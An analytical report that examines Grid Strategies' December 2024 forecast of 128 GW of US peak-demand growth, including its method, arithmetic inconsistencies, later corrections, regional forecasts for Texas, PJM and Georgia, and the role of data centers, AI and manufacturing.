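# Grid Strategies' December 2024 report "Strategic Industries Surging": the 128 GW forecast of US power demand growth

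## What the 128 GW figure measures and how it was calculated

On 5 December 2024, Grid Strategies, a consulting firm for the electric power sector, published a total of the demand growth that US utilities and grid operators were forecasting. *Strategic Industries Surging* (Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, 2024) put it at 128 gigawatts (GW) over the five years from 2024 to 2029, up from 23 GW in the equivalent forecasts two years earlier. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW, based on a comparison on the firm's series page, *Load Growth Forecast Reports*.

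Growth of 128 GW over five years is about 3% a year, a rate that was ordinary until the 1980s. Load, meaning the electric power that customers draw from the grid, rose by an average of 8.8% a year in the 1950s and 7.4% in the 1960s. The rate then fell each decade, to 2.4% in the 1990s, 0.7% in the 2000s and 0.6% in the 2010s. For about a decade, planners had forecast growth of roughly 0.5% a year.

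Grid Strategies first reported a break in that pattern on 12 December 2023. Wilson and Zimmerman (2023), in *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*, found that the national forecast of five-year growth had risen from 2.6% to 4.7% in a year, with the higher forecast equal to 38 GW of growth through 2028. Rob Gramlich, the firm's president, thought the report was probably the first nationwide compilation of utility load forecasts, according to Urgent Communications' *U.S. electricity-load growth forecast jumps 81%, led by data centers, industry*. Wilson and Zimmerman also warned that 38 GW was likely too low, because utilities had prepared the underlying forecasts in early 2023 or late 2022, and several, including Georgia Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, had since raised their expectations. Wilson told Latitude Media for *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* that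 he had thought the 2023 number was "huge".

The Connected Grid Initiative has sponsored the reports since 2023. A law firm's summary of the 2024 edition, *Strategic Industries Surging/Driving U.S. Power Demand* (Wright, 2024), lists the sponsor as the Clean Grid Initiative, which has the same initials and is presumably the same organization. The sponsorship is more relevant to the report's case for new transmission lines than to the 128 GW total, about half of which comes from public filings.

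### Peak demand and Form 714

The 128 GW is growth in summer peak demand, the highest load that planners expect a system to meet in summer. Peak demand differs from energy use, which is load accumulated over time and is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A factory that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 8.76 TWh in a year, while air conditioners that draw 1 GW for 500 hours use 0.5 TWh. Both add 1 GW to the summer peak if they are running when it occurs.

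Wilson and colleagues chose the summer peak because peak demand most closely determines how much transmission a region has to build, and the national peak is higher in summer than in winter. They concede that this choice can hide problems with winter peaks and energy supply. The summer peak is also the slowest-growing of the three measures in the filings they used. Before the team's additions, those filings showed the summer peak rising by about 8% from 2024 to 2029, the winter peak by 10.6% and energy use by 12.5%.

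The filings are on Form 714, which utilities and grid operators submit each year to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of interstate transmission and wholesale power. Each filer submits one load forecast for its territory, which is called a planning area. Grid Strategies counted 66 entities that filed forecasts in 2025.

FERC does not appear to check the load forecasts in the forms for accuracy, and Wilson and colleagues found numerous errors, such as data in the wrong units. Some planning areas also lie inside others, so when a utility and the regional operator around it both file forecasts, a plain sum counts the utility's customers twice. FERC publishes no national total that corrects for this, so Grid Strategies staff used their own judgement about which areas to leave out. They do not list those areas, and someone else using the same forms might get a slightly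 different number. The phrase "official nationwide forecast" in the executive summary is too strong, because the firm calculated the national total itself from the official filings.

The forms also lag behind current expectations. The forecast Georgia Power filed in 2024 was made in late 2023, and the members of MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and lower Mississippi valley, had also finished theirs in 2023. Expectations were changing fast that year, so the lag was significant, and Grid Strategies used other sources in addition to the filings.

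### The sum, step by step

The calculation starts from a 2024 summer peak of 813.5 GW, the total across planning areas in the 2024 filings. The same filings forecast a 2029 peak of 879.8 GW, an increase of 66.3 GW, or 1.6% a year.

Wilson and colleagues then added 61.4 GW of "forecast updates" for four fast-growing areas. Nearly all of it was for Texas, Georgia and the territory of PJM, the grid operator for thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, and the rest was for the Pacific Northwest. The updates were not final, and each is the firm's best estimate of how much a planning area would add to its forecast if it published a new one that day. They raise the 2029 peak to 941.2 GW, which is 127.7 GW above the starting point of 813.5 GW, though the published table lists the increase as 128.2 GW, or 15.8%. Growth from 813.5 GW to 941.2 GW over five years is a compound rate of 3.0% a year.

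Nearly half of the 128 GW comes from Grid Strategies' own reading of preliminary documents. This is also the part the firm corrected in 2025, giving totals of 116 and 120 GW.

The table below compares the 2024 result with the earlier filings. All rows cover growth from 2024 to 2029, and the starting values for the 2022 and 2023 filings are the 2029 peak minus that growth.

| Forecasts used | Peak in 2024 (GW) | Peak in 2029 (GW) | Growth (GW) |
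|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 filings | about 817 | 840.5 | 23 |
| 2023 filings | about 820 | 858.9 | 39 |
| 2024 filings | 813.5 | 879.8 | 66 or 67 |
| 2024 filings plus updates | 813.5 | 941.2 | 128 |

The 39 GW for the 2023 filings is one more than the 38 GW in the 2023 report because the window is a year later. The first and last rows use different methods, so the "five-fold" rise in the report's headline compares filings alone in 2022 with filings plus updates in 2024. Based on filings alone, the forecast still nearly tripled in two years, from 23 GW to about 67 GW.

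Wilson and colleagues also break the 128 GW into 23 GW from the 2022 filings, a 39 GW increase in the 2024 filings, and 61 GW of updates, which add up to 123 GW. The 39 GW is the rise in the forecast 2029 peak, from 840.5 to 879.8 GW; the 2023 filings also showed growth of 39 GW, but this is a coincidence. Most of the missing 5 GW comes from a lower starting point. The 2022 filings assumed a 2024 peak of about 817 GW, and the 2024 filings started about 4 GW lower, which increases the growth without changing the forecast 2029 peak.

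That lower start may be partly a mistake. The table of planning areas shows New York growing by 4.6 GW through 2029, but the report's chart of growth rates gives New York 0.5% a year, which would add less than 1 GW to a peak of 32.3 GW. A 2024 value for New York about 4 GW too low would explain both this mismatch and nearly all of the drop in the national starting point. If this inference, which rests on the arithmetic alone, is right, the method should have yielded about 124 GW.

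The report gives three figures for the 2029 peak. The filings and updates add up to 941 GW. A page on data centers has 942 GW, the sum of 813.5 GW and the rounded-up growth of 128.2 GW. The opening chart has 947 GW, probably by mistake, because that is the 880 GW planners had filed for 2029 plus 67 GW of growth already included in it. The same mistake seems to explain why the text gives a 107 GW increase in the forecast since 2022 (947 minus 840), while the table beside it gives 100.7 GW. The growth in the filings appears as both 66 and 67 GW, depending on whether one subtracts the national totals or adds up the areas. These differences don't change the forecast much, but 941 GW is the number to use.

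### How the press read the number

Grid Strategies compiled its total from other people's forecasts and did not model the economy or data-center construction itself. Those forecasts did not all cover the same thing. For example, MISO's reliability forecast assumes an average year and counts only committed customers, whereas the Texas number includes a share of customers who had not signed anything. The total therefore has no single level of confidence. Wilson and colleagues wrote that it might be an underestimate or an overestimate.

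Bloomberg Law's *US Electricity Demand Forecast to Surge 16% Over Next Five Years* (2024) said utilities expected customers to need "as much as 128 gigawatts of new capacity", but the figure measures growth in peak demand. Capacity usually means power plants, and the amount of new plant a country needs can be more or less than the growth in its peak. Utilities need extra plants to keep a reserve above the peak and to replace those that retire, but they need fewer if existing plants have spare capacity or if transmission lines let one region borrow from another.

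"As much as" is a little off too, because it presents a sum of mostly central estimates as a ceiling. E&E News' *Estimates jump again for AI-fueled power demand* used the same words, though it correctly described the quantity as peak demand and explained that the firm had added its own estimates. The headline of American Experiment's *U.S. energy demand to rise 15% in next 5 years* replaced peak demand with energy, but the report's only five-year energy forecast was the 12.5% in the filings. Downing (2024), in *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises*, referred to peak demand but repeated the 947 GW from the opening chart, which is inconsistent with the 128 GW and 15.8% in the same sentence. Wright's summary gives growth of 122 GW, which matches none of the report's totals.

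Utility Dive gave one of the more careful accounts, separating the 67 GW in the filings from the 61 GW that the firm thought could be added. Gramlich told the publication that the 2023 report had attracted attention because few people had understood how much growth was possible. He said that by the end of 2024 it was hard to attend an industry conference without hearing about it.

### Later forecasts and measured peaks

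Grid Strategies published its next report on 18 November 2025, and its series page still listed that edition as the latest in August 2026. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) put growth at 166 GW, from 829 GW in 2025 to 995 GW in 2030. The 128 GW figure covers a period that starts and ends a year earlier, so the two are not directly comparable. Extending the 2024 forecast by one year at 3% growth raises it from 941 GW in 2029 to about 969 GW in 2030. By this rough comparison, the forecast for 2030 rose by about 26 GW.

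The later total also depends much less on the firm's own estimates. Grid Strategies made only one addition, of 16 GW, for SPP, the grid operator for the central plains. The remaining 150 GW or so came from planners' Form 714 filings. A year earlier, planners had forecast 64 GW for the same five years. The newer filings included much of the growth that Grid Strategies had tried to anticipate with its 2024 updates.

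The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid reliability standards, has also raised its forecasts repeatedly. Its forecast of ten-year growth in summer peak demand rose from 55 GW in 2022 to 80, 132 and then 224 GW, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. The 224 GW forecast covers North America, not just the United States, and relies on industry projections from mid-2025, as Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* explains. This forecast is weak confirmation of the Grid Strategies total, because both organizations largely compile what planners expect.

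The November 2025 report includes a short test of planners' forecasting accuracy. In their 2022 filings, planners forecast growth of 18 GW, from 804 GW in 2022 to 822 GW in 2025. Wilson and colleagues compare this with "an actual 25 GW", based on a 2025 peak of 829 GW. However, the 829 GW is the sum of the planning areas' 2025 forecasts for that year, and Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, call it an "estimated peak load". The test therefore shows that planners raised their forecasts for 2025 as the year approached, but it doesn't compare those forecasts with measured demand.

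*U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, reports that measured demand in the Lower 48 states reached 759.2 GW on 29 July 2025, 1.9% above the July 2024 record of 745.0 GW. The Grid Strategies totals are much higher, at 813.5 GW for 2024 and 829 GW for 2025, partly because the filings give each area's own highest hour, whenever it falls, while EIA measures a single hour for the whole country. The levels are therefore not comparable, but the growth rates roughly are, and the Grid Strategies totals also rise by 1.9%.

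EIA attributes the record partly to hot weather, so it is limited evidence. The 1.9% rise is also closer to the 1.6% a year in the 2024 filings than to the 3.0% with updates. That is only weak evidence against the updates, because many of the large projects behind them were not due to draw full power in the first year.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about energy. The Edison Electric Institute (2026), the trade association of investor-owned utilities, reported that US electric output passed 100,000 gigawatt-hours in a week for the first time between 28 June and 4 July, during a severe heat wave. Output over the preceding twelve months was up 2.3%, close to the average of 2.4% a year through 2029 that the energy forecasts in the 2024 filings imply. Growth would have to speed up a great deal to reach the 5.7% a year that the November 2025 report forecasts for 2025 to 2030.

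In 2024, ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, filed a load forecast of 88.1 GW for 2029. Its load had already passed that level by 22 July 2026, when it reached a record 91.1 GW, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026).

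## Where the growth was forecast: Texas, PJM and Georgia

Three planning areas account for two-thirds of the 128 GW. Wilson and colleagues put growth through 2029 at 42.8 GW for ERCOT, 29.6 GW for PJM and 13.0 GW for Georgia Power, the main utility in Georgia. The same three areas account for 59.4 of the 61.4 GW of updates that Grid Strategies added to the filings. The other 2 GW is for the Pacific Northwest, where three regional organizations publish different forecasts for roughly the same territory.

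In the filings alone, PJM leads with 14.4 GW and MISO comes second with 9.1 GW, while Texas, at 5.9 GW, is slightly behind SPP. Without the updates, ERCOT, PJM and Georgia Power make up only 39% of national growth. The forecast's concentration in these three areas therefore depends heavily on how Grid Strategies interpreted their preliminary documents.

The table shows growth in summer peak demand from 2024 to 2029, in GW. The first column is the December 2024 total minus the update, and the last column includes the 2025 corrections.

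| Planning area | Filings only | Update | December 2024 total | April 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 5.9 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| PJM | 14.4 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| Georgia Power | 5.7 | 7.3 | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| MISO | 9.1 | none | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Pacific Northwest | 5.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| SPP | 6.3 | none | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| New York | 4.6 | none | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| All others | 15.5 | none | 15.5 | 15.5 |
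| Total | about 67 | 61.4 | 128.2 | 116.6 (published as 120.3) |

### From requests to forecasts

A data center developer first asks a utility for a connection. The request commits the developer to little, and some developers ask several utilities about the same project. A signed contract is better evidence that the load will appear, but the customer may still finish late or draw less power than planned. Only the power a customer is actually drawing, called load in service, counts toward a measured peak.

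Planners therefore tend to discount requests before adding them to a forecast. If they count each request at half its size, a 1 GW project adds 0.5 GW, though it may end up drawing nearly 1 GW or nothing. Discounting can work well across many projects that succeed or fail independently, but it works badly if many fail for the same reason, such as a fall in investment. In their November 2025 report, Wilson and colleagues note that utilities' errors can also be correlated, because utilities may share assumptions about how many projects will be completed, how much power they will use and when.

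### Texas

By November 2024, Oncor, the transmission company for the Dallas area, had received requests for 103 GW of new load, including 82 GW from data centers. Some individual customers in Texas were asking for as much as 4 GW.

ERCOT included only some of these requests in its mid-year update, which identified 52.7 GW of growth for 2029. Data centers, including cryptocurrency miners, accounted for 28 GW, hydrogen plants and other industrial projects for 18 GW, and ordinary growth for about 6 GW. Recent Texas legislation required ERCOT to include large customers without signed contracts if they had an officer letter, a transmission company's signed statement that the customer is likely to need power. Officer letters supported 64% of the large-load growth and signed contracts supported 31%. The remaining 5% was in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region in West Texas and New Mexico.

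Wilson and colleagues counted officer-letter load at half, as ERCOT did for long-range planning. The full mid-year forecast for 2029 was 141 GW, the sum of the 88.1 GW in the filing and the 52.7 GW. Removing half of the officer-letter load, about 16 GW, leaves 125 GW, which is 36.9 GW more than ERCOT had filed. ERCOT had not adopted the 125 GW figure.

The 43 GW forecast for Texas depends heavily on how much Grid Strategies discounted officer letters. Growth would have been about 59 GW if it had counted the letters in full and about 27 GW if it had ignored them. The 32 GW difference is a quarter of the national total.

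Some growth may also be counted twice. The 52.7 GW includes about 6 GW of ordinary growth, which may be the same growth as the 5.9 GW that the filed forecast already included for 2024 to 2029. However, Wilson and colleagues describe the 141 GW as the mid-year forecast itself, so the total may be right and only the breakdown imprecise.

### PJM and Georgia Power

PJM relies on its member utilities to report large new customers. When PJM made its 2024 filing, the utilities expected these customers to add 15 GW by 2029. By late November 2024, they had doubled that to 30 GW in preliminary requests for PJM's next forecast. Grid Strategies' update of 15.2 GW roughly equals the increase, so the firm apparently made no further allowance for projects that might fail or requests that PJM might reduce.

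Utilities in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana forecast about as much large-load growth as Dominion, the utility serving northern Virginia's cluster of data centers, known as Data Center Alley. Northern Virginia had received much of the attention. Some of the growth forecast in the other three states was for factories. PJM's forecast also included about 5 GW from electric vehicles and other causes.

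Georgia Power publishes a quarterly report on its pipeline of possible large customers. In late 2024 the pipeline for 2029 was 25.8 GW, more than the 22.4 GW peak the company had forecast for its whole system that year. Data centers made up over 85% of it. The company's forecasting model allows for customers who choose another utility, abandon their projects or use less power than they announced.

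Grid Strategies inferred that Georgia Power's forecast included about half of the pipeline. The pipeline had grown by almost 15 GW since the company's 2023 plan, and half of that growth accounted for the 7.3 GW update. According to a note on the same page, the company's large-load forecast had risen by only about 3 GW since its last filing. Grid Strategies doesn't explain the difference.

Wilson and colleagues also criticized Georgia Power's forecast as too cautious about shortages, writing that it was designed to have a 95% probability of being too high. A utility could have reasons to plan for unusually high demand, since running short of power is costly. But most of the other forecasts in the national total are for an average year, so including a deliberately high one biases the total upward. Grid Strategies also added 7.3 GW of its own to Georgia Power's forecast.

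### MISO

MISO covers parts of 15 states from Minnesota to Louisiana. Its forecast peak for 2029 was 138.4 GW, larger than even the updated Texas forecast, but its expected growth was only 9.1 GW, or about 1.4% a year. MISO's filing consists of forecasts reported by its members. Part of the gap in growth between the two regions comes from how they count uncommitted customers. MISO's reliability forecast leaves them out, while Texas counted many of them at half their load.

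In December 2024 MISO released a forecast that used a new method. MISO told Wilson and colleagues that it started from public data-center announcements and outside estimates, then applied a 40% attrition rate to allow for supply-chain delays, gradual ramp-up and other uncertainty. MISO thought there was little risk of counting projects twice, but stakeholders questioned its approach, and MISO did not release the details of its data-center forecast.

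The new forecast for 2029 was about 2 GW below the filing, even though it included Meta's planned data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Grid Strategies had reasonably suggested that MISO's forecast might be slow to reflect new load because MISO relies on its members' reports, but in this case the newer forecast was lower.

### The corrections of 2025

The updates can be checked directly against the forecasts that planning areas published next. In February 2025, Wilson and colleagues cut the PJM update from 15.2 to 10.4 GW and the Georgia Power update from 7.3 to 2.2 GW to match newly published forecasts. They also subtracted 2.2 GW for MISO. Together, these changes lowered forecast national growth to 116 GW. In April, after ERCOT presented a new forecast to its board, they added 4.0 GW for Texas, raising the national total to 120 GW.

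The December updates for ERCOT, PJM and Georgia Power totaled 59.4 GW, 11% more than the 53.5 GW in the corrected table. The combined error was this small partly by luck, because the Texas update was too low while the other two were too high. The PJM update was 46% too high, and the Georgia Power update was more than three times the published increase. Georgia Power's forecast rose by 2.2 GW while its pipeline grew by almost 15 GW, so the company may have given the new requests a weight closer to 15% than 50%, though other changes in its forecast could also have affected that ratio.

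The 120 GW total is wrong too. The rows of the April table add up to 116.6 GW, but the published total is 120.3 GW. The table lowers New York's growth from 4.6 GW to 0.8 GW, and that 3.8 GW reduction almost exactly matches the gap. Wilson and colleagues seem to have corrected the New York row without recalculating the total.

New York's forecast peak for 2029 did not change in that correction, so its 2024 starting value must have risen by 3.8 GW. This supports the earlier inference that the December report started New York about 4 GW too low. With all the corrections, the 2024 forecast is about 117 GW of national growth, 9% less than the original 128 GW. The February total was nearly the same only because it still included the New York error and did not include the increase for Texas.

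### The regional forecasts of November 2025

In their 2025 filings, planners raised their forecasts of 2030 peak demand from the previous year's by 48.6 GW for ERCOT, 16.0 GW for PJM and 2.5 GW for Georgia Power. The next table uses figures, in GW, from the November 2025 report by Wilson and colleagues.

| Planning area | 2030 peak, 2024 filings | 2030 peak, November 2025 | Growth, 2025 to 2030 |
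|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 90.3 | 138.9 | 53.2 |
| PJM | 167.9 | 183.9 | 29.7 |
| SPP | 63.7 | 82.0 | 24.2 |
| MISO | 139.2 | 145.5 | 15.6 |
| Georgia Power | 23.3 | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| All others | 408.3 | 419.2 | 35.3 |
| Total | 892.7 | 995.3 | 166.0 |

Texas remained the largest source of forecast growth, but the combined share of ERCOT, PJM and Georgia Power fell from two-thirds of the national total to 55%. The main reason is SPP, where forecast five-year growth rose from 6.3 GW in the 2024 report to 24.2 GW. Most of that increase is a 16 GW addition that Grid Strategies based on a draft transmission plan.

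SPP had underestimated load in both 2022 and 2023, by 3.4% in 2023, which gave some reason to expect an upward revision. But its members did not tell it whether large new loads were data centers, which makes their forecasts hard to check.

ERCOT's transmission companies had submitted forecasts for 2030 that were 62 GW higher than the 138.9 GW in ERCOT's forecast, which implies a peak of about 201 GW and growth of about 115 GW. ERCOT removed more than half of that growth and still forecast the fastest growth of any region, at 10.1% a year.

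PJM was considering adjustments that could add up to 27 GW to its 2030 forecast. The previous year, PJM raised its published forecast by only about two-thirds of the increase that utilities had requested, so the final adjustment could be smaller. Georgia Power's five-year growth forecast was 8.0 GW, close to the previous year's corrected figure of 7.9 GW.

### Texas in 2026

ERCOT's record peak of 91.1 GW, set on 22 July 2026, is the best check on the Texas forecast so far. It was 6.5% higher than the 2023 record of 85.5 GW, according to *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026). Steady growth from the 2024 starting point would have given a 2026 peak of about 97 GW on the way to 125 GW in 2029, or about 84 GW on the way to the filed 88.1 GW. The actual peak was roughly halfway between the two.

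The comparison is rough, because the forecasts generally assume an average year and the July record came during very hot weather. Many of the large customers were also due to arrive later in the period. Even so, the peak would now have to grow by 11% a year for three years to reach 125 GW in 2029, compared with about 2% a year between the records of 2023 and 2026.

Energy use grew faster than that. Wamsted and Feaster found that demand in the first nine months of 2026 was 5.4% higher than a year earlier. DiGangi (2026) reports in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* that average hourly load reached a record 74.5 GW in the week of 22 August. This pattern is consistent with data centers adding load around the clock, although weather could explain some of it.

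ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told a Texas Senate committee in July 2026 that demand would reach roughly 175 GW by 2032 (Cobler 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). DiGangi gives a lower long-term ERCOT forecast of 154 GW by 2035. The numbers may come from versions of the forecast that discount requests differently.

Requests for power had grown far more than either forecast. ERCOT's queue of large loads had reached 438 GW by June 2026, and almost 90% of it was data centers, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. The queue was nearly five times the record peak.

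On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections to the ERCOT grid pending an audit of the queue. Projects could lose access to the grid if they did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, and officials said the pause could affect its next long-term forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

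James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, said on 6 November 2026 that connection queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" and blamed speculation by developers (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra sells electricity and generally benefits from high demand, which makes the remark more credible. But owners of existing power plants can also benefit if planners expect less growth and competitors build fewer new plants.

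ERCOT discounts connection requests before counting them, so an overstated queue could still produce a reasonable forecast. Demand would have to rise 34 GW above the 2026 record to reach 125 GW, an increase equal to about 8% of the queue. Supply could also limit growth. The consultancy Ascend Analytics estimated that more than 80% of the large loads seeking connection would lack matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*), but that still leaves room for 34 GW of new load. The slow growth of the measured peak since 2023 is stronger evidence that the forecast of 125 GW by 2029 was too high.

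## What was expected to cause the growth: data centers, AI and manufacturing

Data centers accounted for most of the new load that customers were requesting in Texas and Georgia. In December 2024, Wilson and colleagues believed data centers also accounted for over 90 GW of the national forecast, about 70% of the 128 GW. They thought manufacturing could add up to 20 GW, and other uses, including electric vehicles and electric heating, another 20 GW.

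This breakdown is much less certain than the total. Only some utilities reported data centers separately from other large customers, and there were no national forecasts of manufacturing demand. In their April 2025 update, Wilson and colleagues called the data-center figure a "rough estimate" that relied on "informed speculation" for some regions.

The 90 GW is also hard to reconstruct from the regional figures. ERCOT had identified 28 GW of data-center growth, which falls to about 19 GW if the discount for officer letters applied equally to data centers and factories. PJM's utilities expected up to 30 GW of large loads, some of them factories. Data centers made up about 85% of Georgia Power's pipeline, and 85% of its forecast growth is 11 GW. These add up to 60 GW. The other 30 GW would have to come from areas with a combined growth of only 43 GW, including New York, whose grid operator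 expected no gigawatt-scale growth in data centers. The 70% figure was probably too high, perhaps because the 90 GW includes some requests at full size that the 128 GW total includes at a discount.

The 90 GW of growth excludes demand from data centers that already existed. These used an average of 20 to 25 GW in 2023, according to *Gridlock* (2024), an article by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Wilson and colleagues described the 90 GW as almost 10% of the forecast 2029 peak. Adding the existing load would bring data centers to about 115 GW, or 12% of that peak.

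### AI's share of data-center load

Data centers also run ordinary business software and mine cryptocurrency, so not all of their load comes from AI. Utilities rarely know how much does. In November 2025, Wilson and colleagues found that no public utility forecast tracked AI load separately. E&E News claimed much more than the data showed when it used the phrase "AI-fueled power demand" in its headline about the 128 GW forecast.

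The December 2024 report put AI at 10 to 20% of data-center demand. It cited McKinsey's estimate that AI would make up 70% of new data-center demand from 2023 to 2030, and inferred that AI's share of total data-center demand would reach about 40%.

AI's 40% share is too low if the other numbers are right. Suppose AI used 15% of an initial 25 GW, or about 4 GW. If data centers then added 90 GW and AI accounted for 70% of that, AI would use 67 GW out of 115 GW, or 58%. For AI's share to be 40%, data centers would have to add only about 17 to 25 GW. Neither McKinsey nor Grid Strategies published this calculation, but it suggests that the 40% fits a much smaller forecast than the 90 GW on the same page.

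McKinsey's 70% may not describe the United States, since Wilson and colleagues labeled the accompanying McKinsey chart "Global". McKinsey's *AI power* gives the figure as the midpoint of a range of scenarios. The figure covers data centers equipped for advanced AI, which may run other work too. However, McKinsey's *AI's power binge* separately forecasts that US data-center use will rise from 147 TWh in 2023 to 606 TWh in 2030. If AI accounted for 70% of that increase, its share of data-center use in 2030 would be 55 to 58%, so the result does not depend on the 90 GW.

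Other estimates differ partly because they define AI differently. McKinsey's *Data center demands* forecasts that global data-center capacity needs will almost triple by 2030, with AI capacity growing 3.5 times to roughly 70% of the total. If so, AI already accounted for more than half of capacity at the start of the forecast. *Data Center Outlook*, from the property firm JLL, puts AI at only about a quarter of the world's data-center workloads in 2025 and perhaps half by 2030. *Rethinking Load Growth*, from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, cites projections of 50 to 70% by 2030.

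*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives the most detailed recent estimate of US data-center electricity use. It used shipments of servers and AI chips to estimate how many would be running each year, multiplied that by the power each would draw, and added storage, networking and cooling. In its main forecast, AI servers use 55% of data-center electricity in 2030, with a range of 53 to 59% across its scenarios.

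The 55% covers only the servers. Adding the cooling and power losses that Smith and colleagues expect at AI facilities raises it to about 62%. Including cryptocurrency mining, which their model leaves out, would lower the share slightly. AI therefore seems likely to use well over half of US data-center electricity by 2030, rather than the 40% that the December 2024 report inferred.

### Why utilities expected more than analysts

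Most outside analysts expected much less growth than utilities did. McKinsey predicted 18 GW of new US data-center load by 2030 and the consultancy Brattle predicted 16 GW, according to slides by Gramlich on the Dallas Fed website. *Load Growth Is Here to Stay, but Are Data Centers?* (Riu, Smiley and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2024 many observers expected at least 15 to 30 GW. Wilson and colleagues gave a range of 10 to 65 GW through 2029. Boston Consulting Group's forecast of 60 to 90 GW was closer to the utilities', though it covered the seven years from 2023 to 2030.

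Wilson and colleagues illustrated the gap with two numbers from Wood Mackenzie, 93 GW of data-center demand announced by six utilities and a "more realistic" national AI buildout of 23 GW over five years. The 93 GW is a sum of the utilities' requests and pipelines, including 59 GW at Oncor in Texas, and not a forecast. Its closeness to the 90 GW in utility forecasts seems to be a coincidence.

The 23 GW is probably growth in all data-center demand, not just AI. Wood Mackenzie assumed growth of 15% a year, the middle of a 10 to 20% range, which would double a base of 20 to 25 GW in five years. Growth of 10 to 20% a year would add 13 to 35 GW.

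Duplicate requests explain part of the gap, since each utility sees only the requests it receives. Evidence from Ohio suggests that some requests are not firm. State regulators ordered AEP Ohio to charge new data centers for at least 85% of the energy they sign up for, whether or not they use it. The utility's data-center requests then fell from over 30 GW to 13 GW (S&P Global, 2025). Some of the lost requests may have been duplicates or speculation, but others may have been real projects that developers moved to cheaper places.

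Even a real project can add much less load than its developer requests. For example, if a 1 GW project has a 70% chance of completion, will use 80% of the power requested, and will be halfway through its ramp-up in 2029, its expected load that year is 0.28 GW. These percentages are illustrative, but small errors in each can add up to a large error in the forecast.

Smith and colleagues report that data centers use only around 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, because they need backup equipment and room for maintenance. Smith and colleagues' 2030 forecast is equivalent to an average draw of 74 GW but 148 GW of connection capacity. Planners who treated requested capacity as actual load would therefore badly overestimate demand.

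Chip supply limits the national total, but individual utilities cannot easily see that limit. Each utility may have good reason to believe its own customers, while the customers together plan to install more chips than manufacturers can make. Riu and colleagues cite a theoretical limit of 70 GW of new US demand by 2030, based on how many chips the world could produce and assuming that most of them go to the United States.

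Another argument was that utilities were expecting too little. Barclays estimated that AI demand could support $3.3 trillion of spending on chips alone through 2028. Wilson and colleagues inferred that even the consensus among investors implied more than 90 GW. But chip spending is only indirect evidence of US load, because buyers can install the chips abroad and power use per dollar changes with each generation.

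### Efficiency

Wilson and colleagues included a chart from an earlier Berkeley Lab study showing that US data centers grew between 2009 and 2015 without using much more electricity, because they became more efficient. They doubted that efficiency gains would offset growth again.

A common measure of data center efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Riu and colleagues note that the average fell from 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.5 in 2022, but it had not improved since 2021. Barclays assumed a PUE of 1.2 for AI data centers when it forecast 10 GW of AI load growth by 2027. Lowering PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 cuts the total energy needed for the same computing by 20%.

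PUE does not measure the efficiency of the chips, where the gains could be larger. Riu and colleagues considered a chip that uses half as much power for the same work. If computing accounts for half of a data center's energy use, such chips would cut 20 GW of new demand to 15 GW.

Barclays argued that more efficient computing could lead people to use more of it, and the evidence so far supports this. Smith and colleagues found that US data-center electricity use rose 14% from 2023 to 2024, even as newer chips did more computing per unit of energy. Making the buildings more efficient would also save little. Smith and colleagues estimate that AI facilities had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, so eliminating all cooling and power losses would save less than 13% of their electricity.

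### The question of a bubble

Wilson and colleagues asked whether the growth in load forecasts was a bubble. They cited a Wall Street Journal article about the 1990s, when expectations of internet-driven demand encouraged companies to build too many power plants, which contributed to the bankruptcies of Calpine and NRG Energy, two large generating companies. The article also called the drivers of demand "more tangible this time". Data-center companies were promising to pay their share of grid costs, in some cases by contract.

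However, AI companies had not yet shown that their revenues could cover their investments. If their projects failed, other customers might have to pay for unused transmission lines and, in some regions, power plants. Data Center Dynamics' *US electricity demand to surge to 128GW by 2029* presented this as a warning that the expansion might be a bubble, but Wilson and colleagues did not say whether it was.

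A bubble in load forecasts is different from a bubble in AI investment. Duplicate requests can inflate a forecast even while AI companies prosper, and the Ohio requests are evidence of this. A collapse in AI investment could make even a careful forecast too high, but later forecasts show less sign of one, as analysts have sharply raised their estimates of data-center demand.

### Manufacturing, hydrogen and the "strategic industries"

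Companies had announced almost 900 US factories for clean energy and transportation since the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized both. They had spent $114 billion building manufacturing plants. But load forecasts included little of the factories' electricity demand. MISO's members reported less than 1 GW of new manufacturing load, although Illinois, Indiana and Michigan were among the main locations for new factories. California, Kentucky, Nevada and Tennessee also had many, but total forecast growth in each state, from all causes, was less than 1 GW.

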